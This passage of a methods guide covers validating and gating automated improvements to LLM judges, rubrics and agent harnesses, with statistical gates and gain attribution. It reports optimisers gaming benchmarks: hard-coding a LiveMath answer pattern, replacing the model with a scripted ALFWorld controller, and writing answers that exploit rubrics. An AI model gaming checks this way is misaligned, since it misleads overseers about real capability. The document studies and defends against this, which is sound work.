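The team should freeze the rubric before anyone sees how A and B compare. If it finds a serious fault afterwards, it can report the results under both the frozen and the corrected rubric, as it would for a revised slice. The correction has to pass the same test as any other edit before it enters the next version of the rubric.

### Limits on length and on the number of rounds

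Rubrics tend to grow because adding an exception for each new error is easier than rewriting a criterion. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) restricts this growth. It lets a model repair criteria that a judge applies too generously, but limits each edited criterion to 150 words, with at most 60 for the main definition. A criterion may have no more than two clauses against gaming, of up to 40 words each, and one condition for when it applies. It may not include topic-specific examples. The model must also choose from seven types of edit, such as capping the score if an answer has a fatal flaw or replacing an abstract term with something the judge can observe.

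A revised criterion also has to pass a test on held-out data. One model writes answers meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose, and a second model checks whether the high-scoring answers do violate it. The edit has to lower the share of successful attacks without reducing agreement between different judges by more than a set amount. When the researchers allowed no loss of agreement on the development data, the share of successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement on the final evaluation fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The attack percentages are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 16 of 22 violations that the checking model reported.

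The edits made the rubrics harder to game but no better at predicting which answers people prefer, and accuracy stayed at about 65%. When the judges simply read the criteria and picked a winner, they did 2 to 3 points worse with the original rubrics than with no rubric. Dropping criteria that did not favour the preferred answer raised average accuracy to 68.6%, roughly the level without a rubric. A team that tests edits should therefore also test deletions, and occasionally check whether the judge needs the rubric.

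Another limit is the number of rounds. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had language models build a separate rubric for each question by adding or splitting criteria. Over fifteen rounds, the rubrics' accuracy in picking the better of two answers rose, then largely levelled off, while the number of criteria, the running time and the cost kept growing. The program stops early if a rubric has not changed for five rounds.

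*Rubrics on Trial* also tests whether a proposed criterion is necessary. Suppose someone on the health team wants to add "lists the possible causes before giving advice". In the first comparison, the causes are deleted from an answer that meets this criterion, and a judge is asked which version is better. The judge will probably prefer the full answer, but perhaps only because the deletion left a gap. In the second, a model writes the best answer it can without listing causes first, then edits that answer to include them. The criterion joins the rubric only if the answer that satisfies it wins both comparisons. The finished rubrics were 79.2% accurate at identifying the better answer when both comparisons were used, and 76.1% with only the first.

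Reading a proposed edit is much less reliable than testing it. In another experiment in the same paper, a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench. Two other models then tried to identify the better rubric. They succeeded in 40% and 15% of cases when they read only the rubrics, and in 91% and 76% when they compared answers written to satisfy each rubric.

### Separating the edit from everything else

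A team that improves its assistant while editing the rubric may credit the edit with changes it did not cause. In *RUBRICOPT*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how to avoid this. They trained a model with a rubric and tested it without the rubric. The trained model reviewed its own failures and found that one clause did not make clear when a claim counted as common knowledge. Its edit added seven words. The researchers then continued training from the same model twice, with the same data and settings, once with the old rubric and once with the edited one.

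| Test | Before further training | After, with the old rubric | After, with the edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, reasoning (% correct) | 14.96 | 18.05 | 17.80 |
| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 6.93 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended requests (% won) | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |

Compared with the old rubric under equal training, the edit lowered the reasoning score by 0.25 points and raised the conversation score by 0.4. Both differences could be due to chance, since each rubric had only one run. A simple before-and-after comparison would instead suggest that the edit raised the reasoning score by 2.8 points and slightly harmed conversation. The model had seen feedback on some of the test items when it proposed the edit, so the results do not show how the edit would do on new tasks.

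The health team can make the same kind of comparison without training anything. If the rubric and the assistant both change in the same week, the team can grade both versions of the assistant with both versions of the rubric. The four scores separate the effect of changing the rubric from that of changing the assistant.

### Validating where the rubric will be used

Automatic optimisation needs many graded examples, and a team that lacks them may generate some with a model. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND compared five ways of building a grader for essays, biology answers and attempts to get harmful output from a model. The simplest, which gives the judge one plain rubric, did best, reducing the average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Having a model refine the rubric did worse, as did using DSPy,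 a tool that searches for better prompts. These methods often added noise or overfitted the synthetic data used to validate them.

The health team should therefore keep its original, plain rubric as a baseline and adopt a later version only if it does better than that baseline when tested against physicians' grades. The team can still use synthetic answers to find possible errors, but should not use them to decide whether to keep an edit.

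Real data from the wrong domain can also mislead a team. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits that passed validation on benchmarks have reduced judges' accuracy in other domains by up to 27.9%. The acceptance test therefore has to use answers from the domain where the team will use the rubric. For the health team, these are replies to recent questions from its own patients, including enough from each important slice. Before a hospital uses the same rubric for discharge letters, its physicians should grade a sample of those letters, even if the rubric has done well on patients' questions.

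## Deciding which changes to keep

After the health team tests a change to its judge, rubric or assistant, it must decide whether the changed version (the candidate) should replace the current one (the incumbent). A gate is the rule for this decision. Most programs that automatically improve agents use a greedy gate, which keeps every candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on the development set. Stricter gates accept fewer useless changes but also reject more good ones.

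### The greedy gate

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports a stress test of the greedy gate on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. An optimiser could change which paragraphs an agent saw and which past cases it kept in memory. The optimiser learned from 20 examples, and the gate scored every candidate on the same 20. After ten rounds, the score on those examples had risen by an average of 24.44 points across five runs. On 100 test questions, the average gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round and had fallen to −2.15 by the tenth.

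One of the accepted changes shows how this can happen. The agent had failed a question about a Lady Gaga remix album, so the optimiser stored the question and its answer in memory. The agent then got that question right. But a test question about a South Korean group's debut album also triggered the memory, because both questions contained the word "album". With the memory active, the agent saw fewer paragraphs and lost one it needed. Across the test set, the change made 13 answers worse and none better.

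The stress test combines a greedy gate with a second mistake, using one set for both fitting and development. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues drew 40 examples per round from a pool of 200, and the greedy gate still failed. In one programming run, a change improved the results on 4 problems, worsened them on 2 and left 34 the same. The gate kept the change, and the average score on 300 test problems fell from 75% to 67%. When results change on 6 problems, a change with no real effect would improve at least 4 of them about a third of the time.

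The health team's larger development set does not solve the problem. Suppose a new judge prompt changes 30 of the 300 development verdicts. If the edit is useless, each changed verdict is as likely to be wrong as right, so there is a 43% chance that 16 or more are right and the edit passes the greedy gate.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this in longer runs, in which an optimiser edited the prompts of small language models that solved arithmetic and science questions. When no large improvement was available, a greedy gate that reused the same 40 questions accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no improvement on a separate set.

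### The Ladder

The simplest remedy is to demand a minimum improvement. Blum and Hardt built their leaderboard algorithm, the Ladder, on this idea, and a team can use it as a gate:

1. Score the candidate on the development set.
2. If it beats the best reported score by more than a set margin, report the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and keep the candidate.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again and keep the incumbent.

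With a margin of 2 points and an incumbent at 80%, five candidates might fare as follows:

| Candidate | Actual score | Reported score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 80% | Reject |
| 2 | 82.7% | 82% | Keep |
| 3 | 83.7% | 82% | Reject |
| 4 | 78.3% | 82% | Reject |
| 5 | 84.3% | 84% | Keep |

The optimiser gets the same answer for the third and fourth candidates, although their scores differ by more than 5 points, so it can't exploit small differences. The reported score can rise at most ten times between 80% and 100%, however many candidates the team submits, so the answers contain little information about the development set.

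Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error of the best reported score grows at most as (log k / n)^(1/3) for k candidates and n cases, apart from a small logarithmic factor. When a leaderboard reports every score, the error can grow much faster, as √(k / n). However, the cube root means that halving the error takes eight times as many cases, rather than the four times needed with a square root. The guarantee covers only the best reported score, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how good the rejected candidates are.

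A second form of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the two versions being compared. If 30 of 300 verdicts change, the margin is √30 / 300, or 1.8 percentage points. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as a heuristic. It corresponds to a test at roughly the 15% level and does not correct for the number of tests or the reuse of the data.

The Ladder still worked well in both trials. Against the voting attack with random answer sheets, its reported score was inflated no more than the luck of the best single sheet would explain. On 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, it changed only a few places in the top ten. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder is weaker against competitors with several accounts, because the number of cases it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

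A margin also blocks small, real improvements. If three edits would each add 1 point, the Ladder with a 2-point margin will probably reject all three. The team can combine them into one candidate and test that instead.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder gives no information about candidates that fall short. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that gives a score for every candidate, but takes it from the fitting set whenever it can. In the health team's terms, it works like this:

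1. Score the candidate on the fitting set and on the development set.
2. Add random noise to a fixed threshold, such as 4 points.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the fitting score.
4. If they differ by more, return the development score with some noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

A judge prompt whose grades match the physicians' on 86% of fitting answers and 84% of development answers would normally get the reply "86%", which reveals only that the two scores are close. A prompt that scores 95% on the fitting answers and 81% on the development answers has overfitted the fitting set, so the reply would be something like "80.6%", and the budget would fall by one.

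Without the noise, an optimiser could submit a series of slightly different candidates, find exactly where the reply switches from one set to the other, and work out the development score from that point. With the right amount of noise, replacing any single development case barely changes the probability of any reply, a property called differential privacy. If no reply depends much on any one case, a candidate based on those replies can't be closely fitted to individual cases. The property also holds when each candidate builds on earlier replies, although it weakens as replies accumulate.

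Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the method on artificial data with 10,000 cases in each of the two sets. Every case had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. An analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on both sets, but with Thresholdout the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 attributes did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

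The number of candidates can be enormous as long as few of them overfit. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) states that the permitted number of uses of a holdout set grows roughly as the square of the number of cases in it. However, the constants in the theory are very large. If a team wants 95% confidence that the scores returned for 100 candidates are all within 5 points of their true values, and expects at most ten candidates to overfit, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 55 million holdout cases. Collecting a fresh set for each candidate would take about 166,000 cases in total.

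Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and their experiment used much looser ones. Later work reduced the amount of data required. *The Everlasting Database* (2018) tightened the analysis, and *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) describes an alternative that needs almost a thousand times less data. The 2019 paper also notes that Thresholdout's users must set both the number of queries and the budget in advance.

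The method is poorly suited to the health team. With 500 fitting and 300 development answers, the two agreement rates would differ by more than 4 points about 17% of the time even if a candidate had not overfitted. An optimiser that reads the fitting errors will also overfit the fitting set with nearly every candidate, and each overfitted candidate is likely to use up some of the budget.

### Betting on a candidate

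A team can also test each candidate statistically. An ordinary test requires the team to decide beforehand how many cases to score. If the team checks the result ten times during scoring and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

E-values allow the team to look as often as it likes. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is no better than the incumbent. ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, calculates it as the winnings in a betting game:

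1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run both versions on the same case. If both are right or both are wrong, go to the next case.
3. If only the candidate is right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the cases run out first.

If the candidate is no better, the game is at best fair, so the average wealth never rises above 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then shows that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. To limit this chance to 1%, the gate would require a wealth of 100.

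Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With one loss the candidate needs ten wins, and with three losses 13. However, with a fixed stake of half the wealth, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the cases where the two versions differ. A candidate that wins 60% of these cases is better than the incumbent, but its wealth usually shrinks as more cases arrive. Smaller stakes can detect such a candidate but take longer.

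ZayxShawn tested PACE on models whose prompts contained one harmful instruction. The optimiser proposed removing it, which was a large improvement, along with many useless edits. Over five runs, PACE accepted only the removal, whereas 30% to 42% of the greedy gate's acceptances were false. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases made the same decisions, so the advantage of betting in this experiment was mainly that it needed fewer evaluations.

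The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a hundred useless candidates could produce up to five false acceptances on average. The limit also holds only if the candidate does not depend on the cases used to test it, so it is no longer guaranteed once earlier results on those cases have guided the optimiser.

Early stopping can save even more evaluation when a round has several candidates. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, run all candidates through the tasks in one shared random order and compare them with a single set of incumbent scores. Their method also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the remaining ones. In six recorded runs, it read 19.4% of the scores on average and reached the same decision in every round as the full set of scores would have given. The method does not reduce overfitting to the fixed set of tasks.

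### An error budget for the whole run

A team that tests one change after another can limit its errors over the whole run in two ways. It can limit the chance of making even one false acceptance (family-wise control) or the expected share of acceptances that are false (false-discovery control). The corrections for the health team's eight slices had the same two aims, but there the team had all its p-values before it decided anything, whereas here it must decide on each change before the next one exists.

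For family-wise control, the team can divide its 5% error budget by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each gets 0.5%, and a betting gate would need evidence of 200. If the number is unknown, the team can give the t-th candidate a share of 1 / (t(t + 1)) of the budget. These shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) never add up to more than 1.

Dividing the error budget does not solve the problem of reusing the same data. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this by telling the optimiser only whether each candidate passed. Their method, REUSE, then divides the error budget among all the histories of acceptances and rejections that could have occurred. For example, with one candidate per round, two acceptances in nine rounds can occur in 36 different patterns, each of which would have led to a particular tenth candidate. Because the optimiser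 learns nothing else from the test cases, a test that allows for all these patterns remains valid.

This protection makes candidates harder to accept in later rounds. Suppose each candidate changes 30 verdicts, the total budget is 5%, and half of it goes to the acceptance tests (REUSE uses the rest to estimate the total improvement). A candidate must be right on at least 23 of the 30 in the first round, and on at least 28 in the tenth round if two candidates have been accepted by then.

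False-discovery control is more forgiving. TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, sets the level for each round with

level = (budget left / rounds left) × (acceptances so far + 1).

The candidate passes if its evidence reaches 1 / level. The round then costs the team its level divided by (acceptances so far + 1), whether or not the candidate passes. With a total budget of 0.10 and ten rounds, a run could begin like this:

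| Round | Acceptances so far | Budget left | Level | Evidence needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 100 | Accept |
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 50 | Reject |
| 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 50 | Accept |
| 4 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 33.3 | |

Each round uses 0.01 of the error allowance, but each acceptance makes the next test easier to pass. After two acceptances, a false third one would make up at most a third of the accepted changes, so the team can test it at a level of 0.03 and still use only 0.01 of the allowance. Under family-wise control, the level would stay at 0.01, because one false acceptance counts as a failure however many good ones came before it.

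TRUST can also have a language model read each proposed change and raise or lower the round's share of the budget, an option the table omits. The guarantee does not depend on the model's judgement, because TRUST fixes the level before scoring the candidate. In an ablation, the final score was 44.9% with the model's advice and 43.8% without it, a difference within the noise.

### How well TRUST works

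Gao and colleagues compared five gates on three benchmarks with two models, running each combination five times for 30 rounds. SGM-B and SGM-H are two versions of an earlier gate with family-wise control. The table shows averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model:

| Gate | Final gain on test questions | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
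| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.11% | 8% |
| SGM-H | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM-B | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST had a far lower share of inferior updates than the greedy gate and the highest average gain. Its gain exceeded that of every other statistical gate in all six combinations, although its lead over PACE ranged from 0.3 to 5.9 points. The two are too close to rank on false acceptances because, judging by the reported averages and standard errors, only two of TRUST's 30 runs and one of PACE's contained an inferior update.

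The starting agents had deliberate faults, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title shown, so a gate could do well by accepting a few large improvements. A team whose assistant already works well will mostly see small improvements, which these gates are more likely to reject.

TRUST's guarantee is also weaker than its results suggest. By default, TRUST tests whether a candidate is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent, not whether it is better, and even a tie counts slightly in the candidate's favour. With the default budget of 0.30, the guarantee is that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates truly lose 10 points or more. When Gao and colleagues removed the 10-point tolerance in one of the six combinations, TRUST accepted no updates. With a tolerance of 15 points, 58% of the accepted updates brought no improvement.

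With the default settings, even this guarantee assumes that a candidate that truly loses 10 points or more will still lose at least 8 points on average on examples reused from earlier rounds. Nobody can check this from the development data alone, and Gao and colleagues offer no method for choosing how large a gap to allow between the two losses. If each round draws 40 of 200 examples, about 90% of the pool has been used by the end of the tenth round, so the assumption soon covers nearly every example.

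Without the allowance, 23% of accepted updates in the same combination brought no improvement. An allowance three times the default reduced that share to zero but also cut the final gain from 11.6 to 7.1 points.

### Choosing a gate

The remedies differ in what they ask of the team:

| Remedy | Data needed | Ease of use | Risk of rejecting real improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Hundreds of cases to find gains of several points | Very easy, with one margin to set | Moderate, mainly for gains near or below the margin |
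| Reusable holdout | Thousands of cases in practice, far more for the formal guarantee | Hard, since threshold, noise and budget all need setting | None directly, but it stops answering when the budget runs out |
| E-value for each candidate | At least eight changed results, and many more for small gains | Easy, about ten lines of code | High for small gains on small sets |
| Family-wise budget | Usually thousands of cases | Easy for a fixed number of candidates, harder with REUSE | Highest, and with REUSE it grows from round to round |
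| False-discovery budget | Most in the first rounds, less after each acceptance | Hard, with several settings and an assumption about reuse | High at first, then lower |

The health team can calculate values for the last column. Suppose again that an edit changes 30 of the 300 development verdicts. On average, half of the changed verdicts will be correct if the edit is useless, and 65% will be correct if it truly adds 3 points.

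| Gate | Useless edit passes | Edit worth 3 points passes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43% | 93% |
| Margin of one standard error (1.8 points) | 18% | 78% |
| Margin of two standard errors (3.7 points) | 2% | 36% |
| Betting half the wealth, evidence of 20 | 3% | 33% |
| Betting half the wealth, evidence of 100 | 0.4% | 12% |
| REUSE, first round | 0.3% | 12% |
| REUSE, tenth round after two acceptances | Almost never | 0.03% |

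These figures assume that the edit does not depend on the 300 answers. With only 30 changed verdicts, none of the gates can reliably distinguish a 3-point gain from no gain, so the team has to choose which error it would rather make, or grade more answers.

Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that false acceptances can do little harm when the development set is large. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classified land by its forest cover. With a development set of 2,000 reused cases, a greedy gate made 75 false acceptances in 30 runs, 19% of all its acceptances, while REUSE made none. Yet true accuracy rose by 7.04 points with the greedy gate and 7.02 with REUSE. The development set overstated the greedy gate's gain by only 0.43 points.

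Dividing the error budget equally among all 1,600 possible candidates also prevented false acceptances, but the gain was only 2.35 points with 2,000 cases, compared with 6.90 with 10,000. REUSE did better on 2,000 cases at least partly because it allocates more of its error budget to the early rounds. Since equal division produced no false acceptances, the experiment doesn't show that allowing for every possible history was necessary.

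A simple margin with a cap on rounds is therefore enough if the team tries few candidates, can easily undo a change and has a fresh confirmation set for the final version. The health team meets all three conditions with its judge. It could allow ten candidates and require a margin of one standard error. If all ten were useless, it would keep about two of them, with little harm. An edit that truly made the judge 3 points worse would pass only about 0.5% of the time. The team should set the cap before the first round, because stopping right after a lucky score also selects on noise.

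A program that runs unattended for hundreds of rounds needs a stricter rule for keeping changes. With the same margin, it could keep dozens of useless changes and would also keep some harmful ones. The team should set an error budget for the whole run, use a larger development set and, if possible, limit feedback to accept or reject. The same precautions apply if the team has no confirmation set or if a bad change could reach patients before anyone notices.

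None of these gates can detect evaluator exploitation, so even when a new version of the assistant passes, the team should have a reference judge or physicians compare some of the new version's answers with the incumbent's before adopting it.

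## Confirming a result and finding out what produced it

Suppose the health team has tried ten judge prompts on its development set, and the best one agreed with the physicians 6 percentage points more often than the current judge. Part of that lead is probably luck. The team still has 400 unused graded answers, enough for one fair test of the new judge. If the new judge passes, the team should also find out what produced the gain, because unused answers often come from the same source as the development set and can have the same flaws.

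### The confirmation run

The team works through these steps in order:

1. Freeze both judges (exact model versions, prompts and settings), the rubric and the analysis code. Record the date and a hash of each file, so that others can check that nothing changed afterwards.
2. Rehearse the whole run on development answers to find software faults.
3. Search the prompts, worked examples and notes for anything that came from the confirmation answers.
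4. Have both judges grade all 400 answers once.
5. Run the planned comparison and report it, whatever the result, with its 95% interval, the number of candidates tried and the number of earlier confirmation runs.

Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, shows why the third step matters. Lee evaluated an agent that answers business questions from a database by running it once on 80 test questions. Before the run, Lee noticed that five phrases in the agent's hand-written synonym list matched 16 test questions but no development or validation questions, so they could only have come from the test set. Lee deleted the phrases but still disclosed the earlier exposure to the test set, because other design choices might also have drawn on it.

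A run can also fail for technical reasons. In *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (2026), a faulty check marked all 32 parts of a preregistered run as invalid before the program had saved any results. The researchers corrected the check, tested it on old data and ran the experiment once more. They had decided beforehand that a second invalid run would end the attempt. The rerun was fair because nobody had seen a result. If the health team's program crashed after showing the agreement rates, the team would have to report both runs.

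### If the new judge passes, and if it fails

Suppose the two judges disagree on 40 of the 400 answers. The run might end in either of these ways:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new judge is right | 29 | 23 |
| Only the old judge is right | 11 | 17 |
| Gain in agreement | 4.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 95% interval | 0.6 to 8.4 | −2.4 to 5.4 |

The intervals assume a correlation of 0.2 between the four answers to each question. If the team treated the answers as independent, the intervals would extend 3.1 points in each direction instead of 3.9. Accounting for related items can change the conclusion. Lee's agent beat a larger model by 23.7 points, with an interval of 11.2 to 37.5, but the interval included zero when Lee grouped questions built from the same template.

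If the new judge passes, the team adopts it and reports a gain of 4.5 points rather than the 6 points from development. The interval needs no correction for the ten candidates, because the team did not use the confirmation answers to choose among them. Earlier confirmation runs do matter, because a team that tested five useless judges, each on its own new set, would have about a 12% chance of seeing at least one pass.

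If the new judge fails, the team drops the claim that it agrees with physicians more often. The team can make a narrower claim if the plan provided for one. For example, the plan might accept a cheaper judge as long as the interval rules out a loss of more than 3 points, and the lower end of −2.4 would then be good enough.

Either way, the 400 answers can't confirm anything about a later judge that the team designs knowing this result. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests demoting an old test set to a validation set, and *A Methodology for Evaluating RAG Systems* (2024) calls for a new test set once anyone refines the system after using the old one. Demoting the 400 answers increases the team's development set from 300 to 700 answers and lowers the smallest gain it can reliably detect from 5.0 to about 3.3 points. However, the next confirmation run needs new answers and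 more of the physicians' time.

In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) removed three quarters of the specialised subnetworks from a language model to fit it into less memory, and the smaller model often got stuck repeating itself. In development, an edit to its weights raised the number of programming problems it solved from 71 to 81 out of 120. Jha then froze the edit and tested it once on 124 other problems, where the model solved 68 with the edit and 74 without it.

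Jha abandoned the edit and used the model's answers to those 124 problems to fit a different method. Jha then tested that method on 130 untouched problems. The model solved 116 of them with the method and 104 without it, a gain of 9.2 percentage points with an interval of 3.1 to 15.4.

Readers can follow such a history only if each result has a label. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) labels one stage as development and the next, which tests a frozen rule on new data sets, as confirmation. It labels a later comparison of ten rules as exploratory because the researchers already knew the confirmation results.

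### Flaws that every split shares

If a result also holds on unused cases, it is unlikely to be luck, but the old and new cases may share a flaw. LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, has such a flaw. Many of its questions include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. In the data splits described below, this option was the right answer every time it appeared.

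In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) used three programs to optimise agents on 35 LiveMath questions, 21 of which contained the option. All three found the pattern. Meta-Harness, which rewrites harness code, made the agent choose the option whenever its wording appeared. SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions, made the option the default answer. AHE, which can change prompts, tools and memory, added a rule to the prompt.

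A small model with the Meta-Harness code then answered 124 new questions. It correctly answered all 53 questions where the option appeared, but only 22 of the other 71. An agent could score 43% by choosing that option whenever it appeared and leaving every other question blank, so the model's overall score of 60% could give a misleading impression of mathematical ability.

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Meta-Harness raised the success rate of a model with 0.8 billion parameters from 0% to 100% on 50 games, but the final harness never called the model. The harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503. It looked up where each object was likely to be, matched the task against fixed wordings and followed set steps, such as taking anything that needed cooling to the fridge.

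This controller also won 93.3% of 120 new games, including task types missing from the first 50. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code for Meta-Harness, may already have learned about the benchmark during training. The controller is a good solution for winning ALFWorld games, but it is poor evidence of a better household agent because its recipes could fail if the wording or rules changed slightly.

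### Dividing a gain into its sources

Ding and colleagues' method, Harness-Delta Attribution (HDA), divides a gain into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder. It compares the old and the optimised harness with two further versions:

- **The compute-matched baseline** is the old harness with as much computation per task as the optimised one. If the optimised harness calls the model ten times per task and the old one calls it once, the old one gets ten attempts, perhaps with a majority vote among the answers.
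- **The neutralised harness** is the optimised harness without the shortcuts that reviewers found in it.

With S for a version's score, the three parts are

T = S(compute-matched baseline) − S(old harness),

O = S(optimised harness) − S(neutralised harness),

G = S(neutralised harness) − S(compute-matched baseline).

T is the gain from extra computation, O the gain from overfitting and G the remainder. When the three are added, the scores of the two extra versions cancel, so

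T + O + G = S(optimised harness) − S(old harness).

Suppose a program has rewritten the health assistant's harness, and the pass rate on the fitting questions has risen from 60% to 72%. The new harness drafts five answers and submits the best. It also contains the rule "if the question mentions a long flight, warn of a blood clot", because every such question on file was about one. The team scores the two additional versions:

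| Version | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Old harness | 60% |
| Old harness with five drafts | 65% |
| New harness without the flight rule | 68% |
| New harness | 72% |

Of the 12 points gained, 5 come from the extra drafts and 4 from the flight rule, which leaves 3 that may reflect a better harness. The gain from the extra drafts may carry over to patients, but the team could have achieved it without any optimisation, and every answer requires those drafts.

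Jha's last test included a compute-matched baseline of this kind. Both models could abandon an answer that had begun to repeat itself and try again, making up to three attempts in total. Retrying alone raised the older model's score from 89 problems to 104. If only the new method had been allowed to retry, it would have appeared to gain 27 problems instead of 12.

### What the attribution found

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 settings, each a combination of a model, an optimiser and a benchmark. They first tested whether the gain on the fitting tasks was statistically significant, which it was in 21 settings. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain in these settings and extra computation for 14%, leaving a remainder of 32%. In 14 of the 21, overfitting and extra computation together made up more than half of the gain.

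The averages hide large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath, mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE, creative associations | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% is therefore not an estimate for optimised harnesses in general. Of the 21 settings, 13 came from ALFWorld and LiveMath, where shortcuts were easy to find. In the other eight, the average share of overfitting was 3%.

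On CREATE, which rewards long and varied lists of answers, the optimisers mostly increased the number of model calls. In one setting, Meta-Harness made 20 calls per task, and the compute-matched baseline recovered about half the gain. In another, that baseline scored higher than the optimised harness.

On SWE-bench Verified, one small model solved 13 more of the 48 tasks used for fitting after optimisation. HDA attributed three of these to a shortcut, three to extra computation and seven to the remainder. The remainder included a useful general change that warned the agent whenever an attempted edit had not changed any file.

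Ding and colleagues also tested whether a validation set would have prevented the overfitting. In each of the 16 Meta-Harness settings, they compared the harness that scored best on the fitting tasks with the one that scored best on a separate validation set. Choosing by validation score improved the result on held-out tasks in 10 settings and worsened it in 6. If neither way of choosing were more likely to give the better result, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 45% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that validation helped.

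The average improvement was 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.8 on LiveMath. The LiveMath validation set had 18 questions, and the option that was always right also appeared in those.

### Limits of the attribution

In HDA, an agent searches the harness for shortcuts and a human reviews what it finds. Any improvement from shortcuts they miss, or can't remove without damaging the rest of the harness, counts towards the remainder. The overfitting share is therefore a lower bound, and the remainder is an upper bound on the improvement that would carry over to other tasks.

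Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a shortcut. One SWE-bench harness warned the agent when a patch added 12 or more lines, because successful patches on the tasks used for fitting had been short. HDA treated this rule as overfitting, but some programmers would call keeping patches short a sensible habit.

Matching compute involves a similar choice. If the old harness is scored as successful whenever any of its attempts succeeds, more of the gain is attributed to extra computation than if only its majority-vote answer is scored.

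The identity also has no separate term for luck. A harness that happens to suit the fitting tasks keeps that advantage after reviewers remove its shortcuts, so it becomes part of the remainder. Two SWE-bench harnesses had a remainder of 100% and still did worse than the old harness on held-out tasks. For one of them, the original gain was a net four tasks out of 48. This gain was significant under Ding and colleagues' test, but it would not be under an exact paired test, even if four tasks had improved and none had got worse. A team therefore needs both the attribution and a test on new tasks.

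### Gains that transfer

The strongest test of a gain uses tasks from a different source. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026), which optimises agents that handle several kinds of media, reports results on the tasks used for optimisation, on new examples from the same data set, and on other data sets without further changes. For the health team, the other data set could be questions from another clinic.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found gains that passed such a test. Over eight days, their system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent, a program that improves code step by step against a given measure. It kept seven of them, each because the average score on hidden data had risen. The researchers then ran the agent on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, alongside an agent that their company's engineers had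 developed over two years. The table gives each score with one standard error:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After seven rewrites | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, optimisation contests | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, research code | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
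| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
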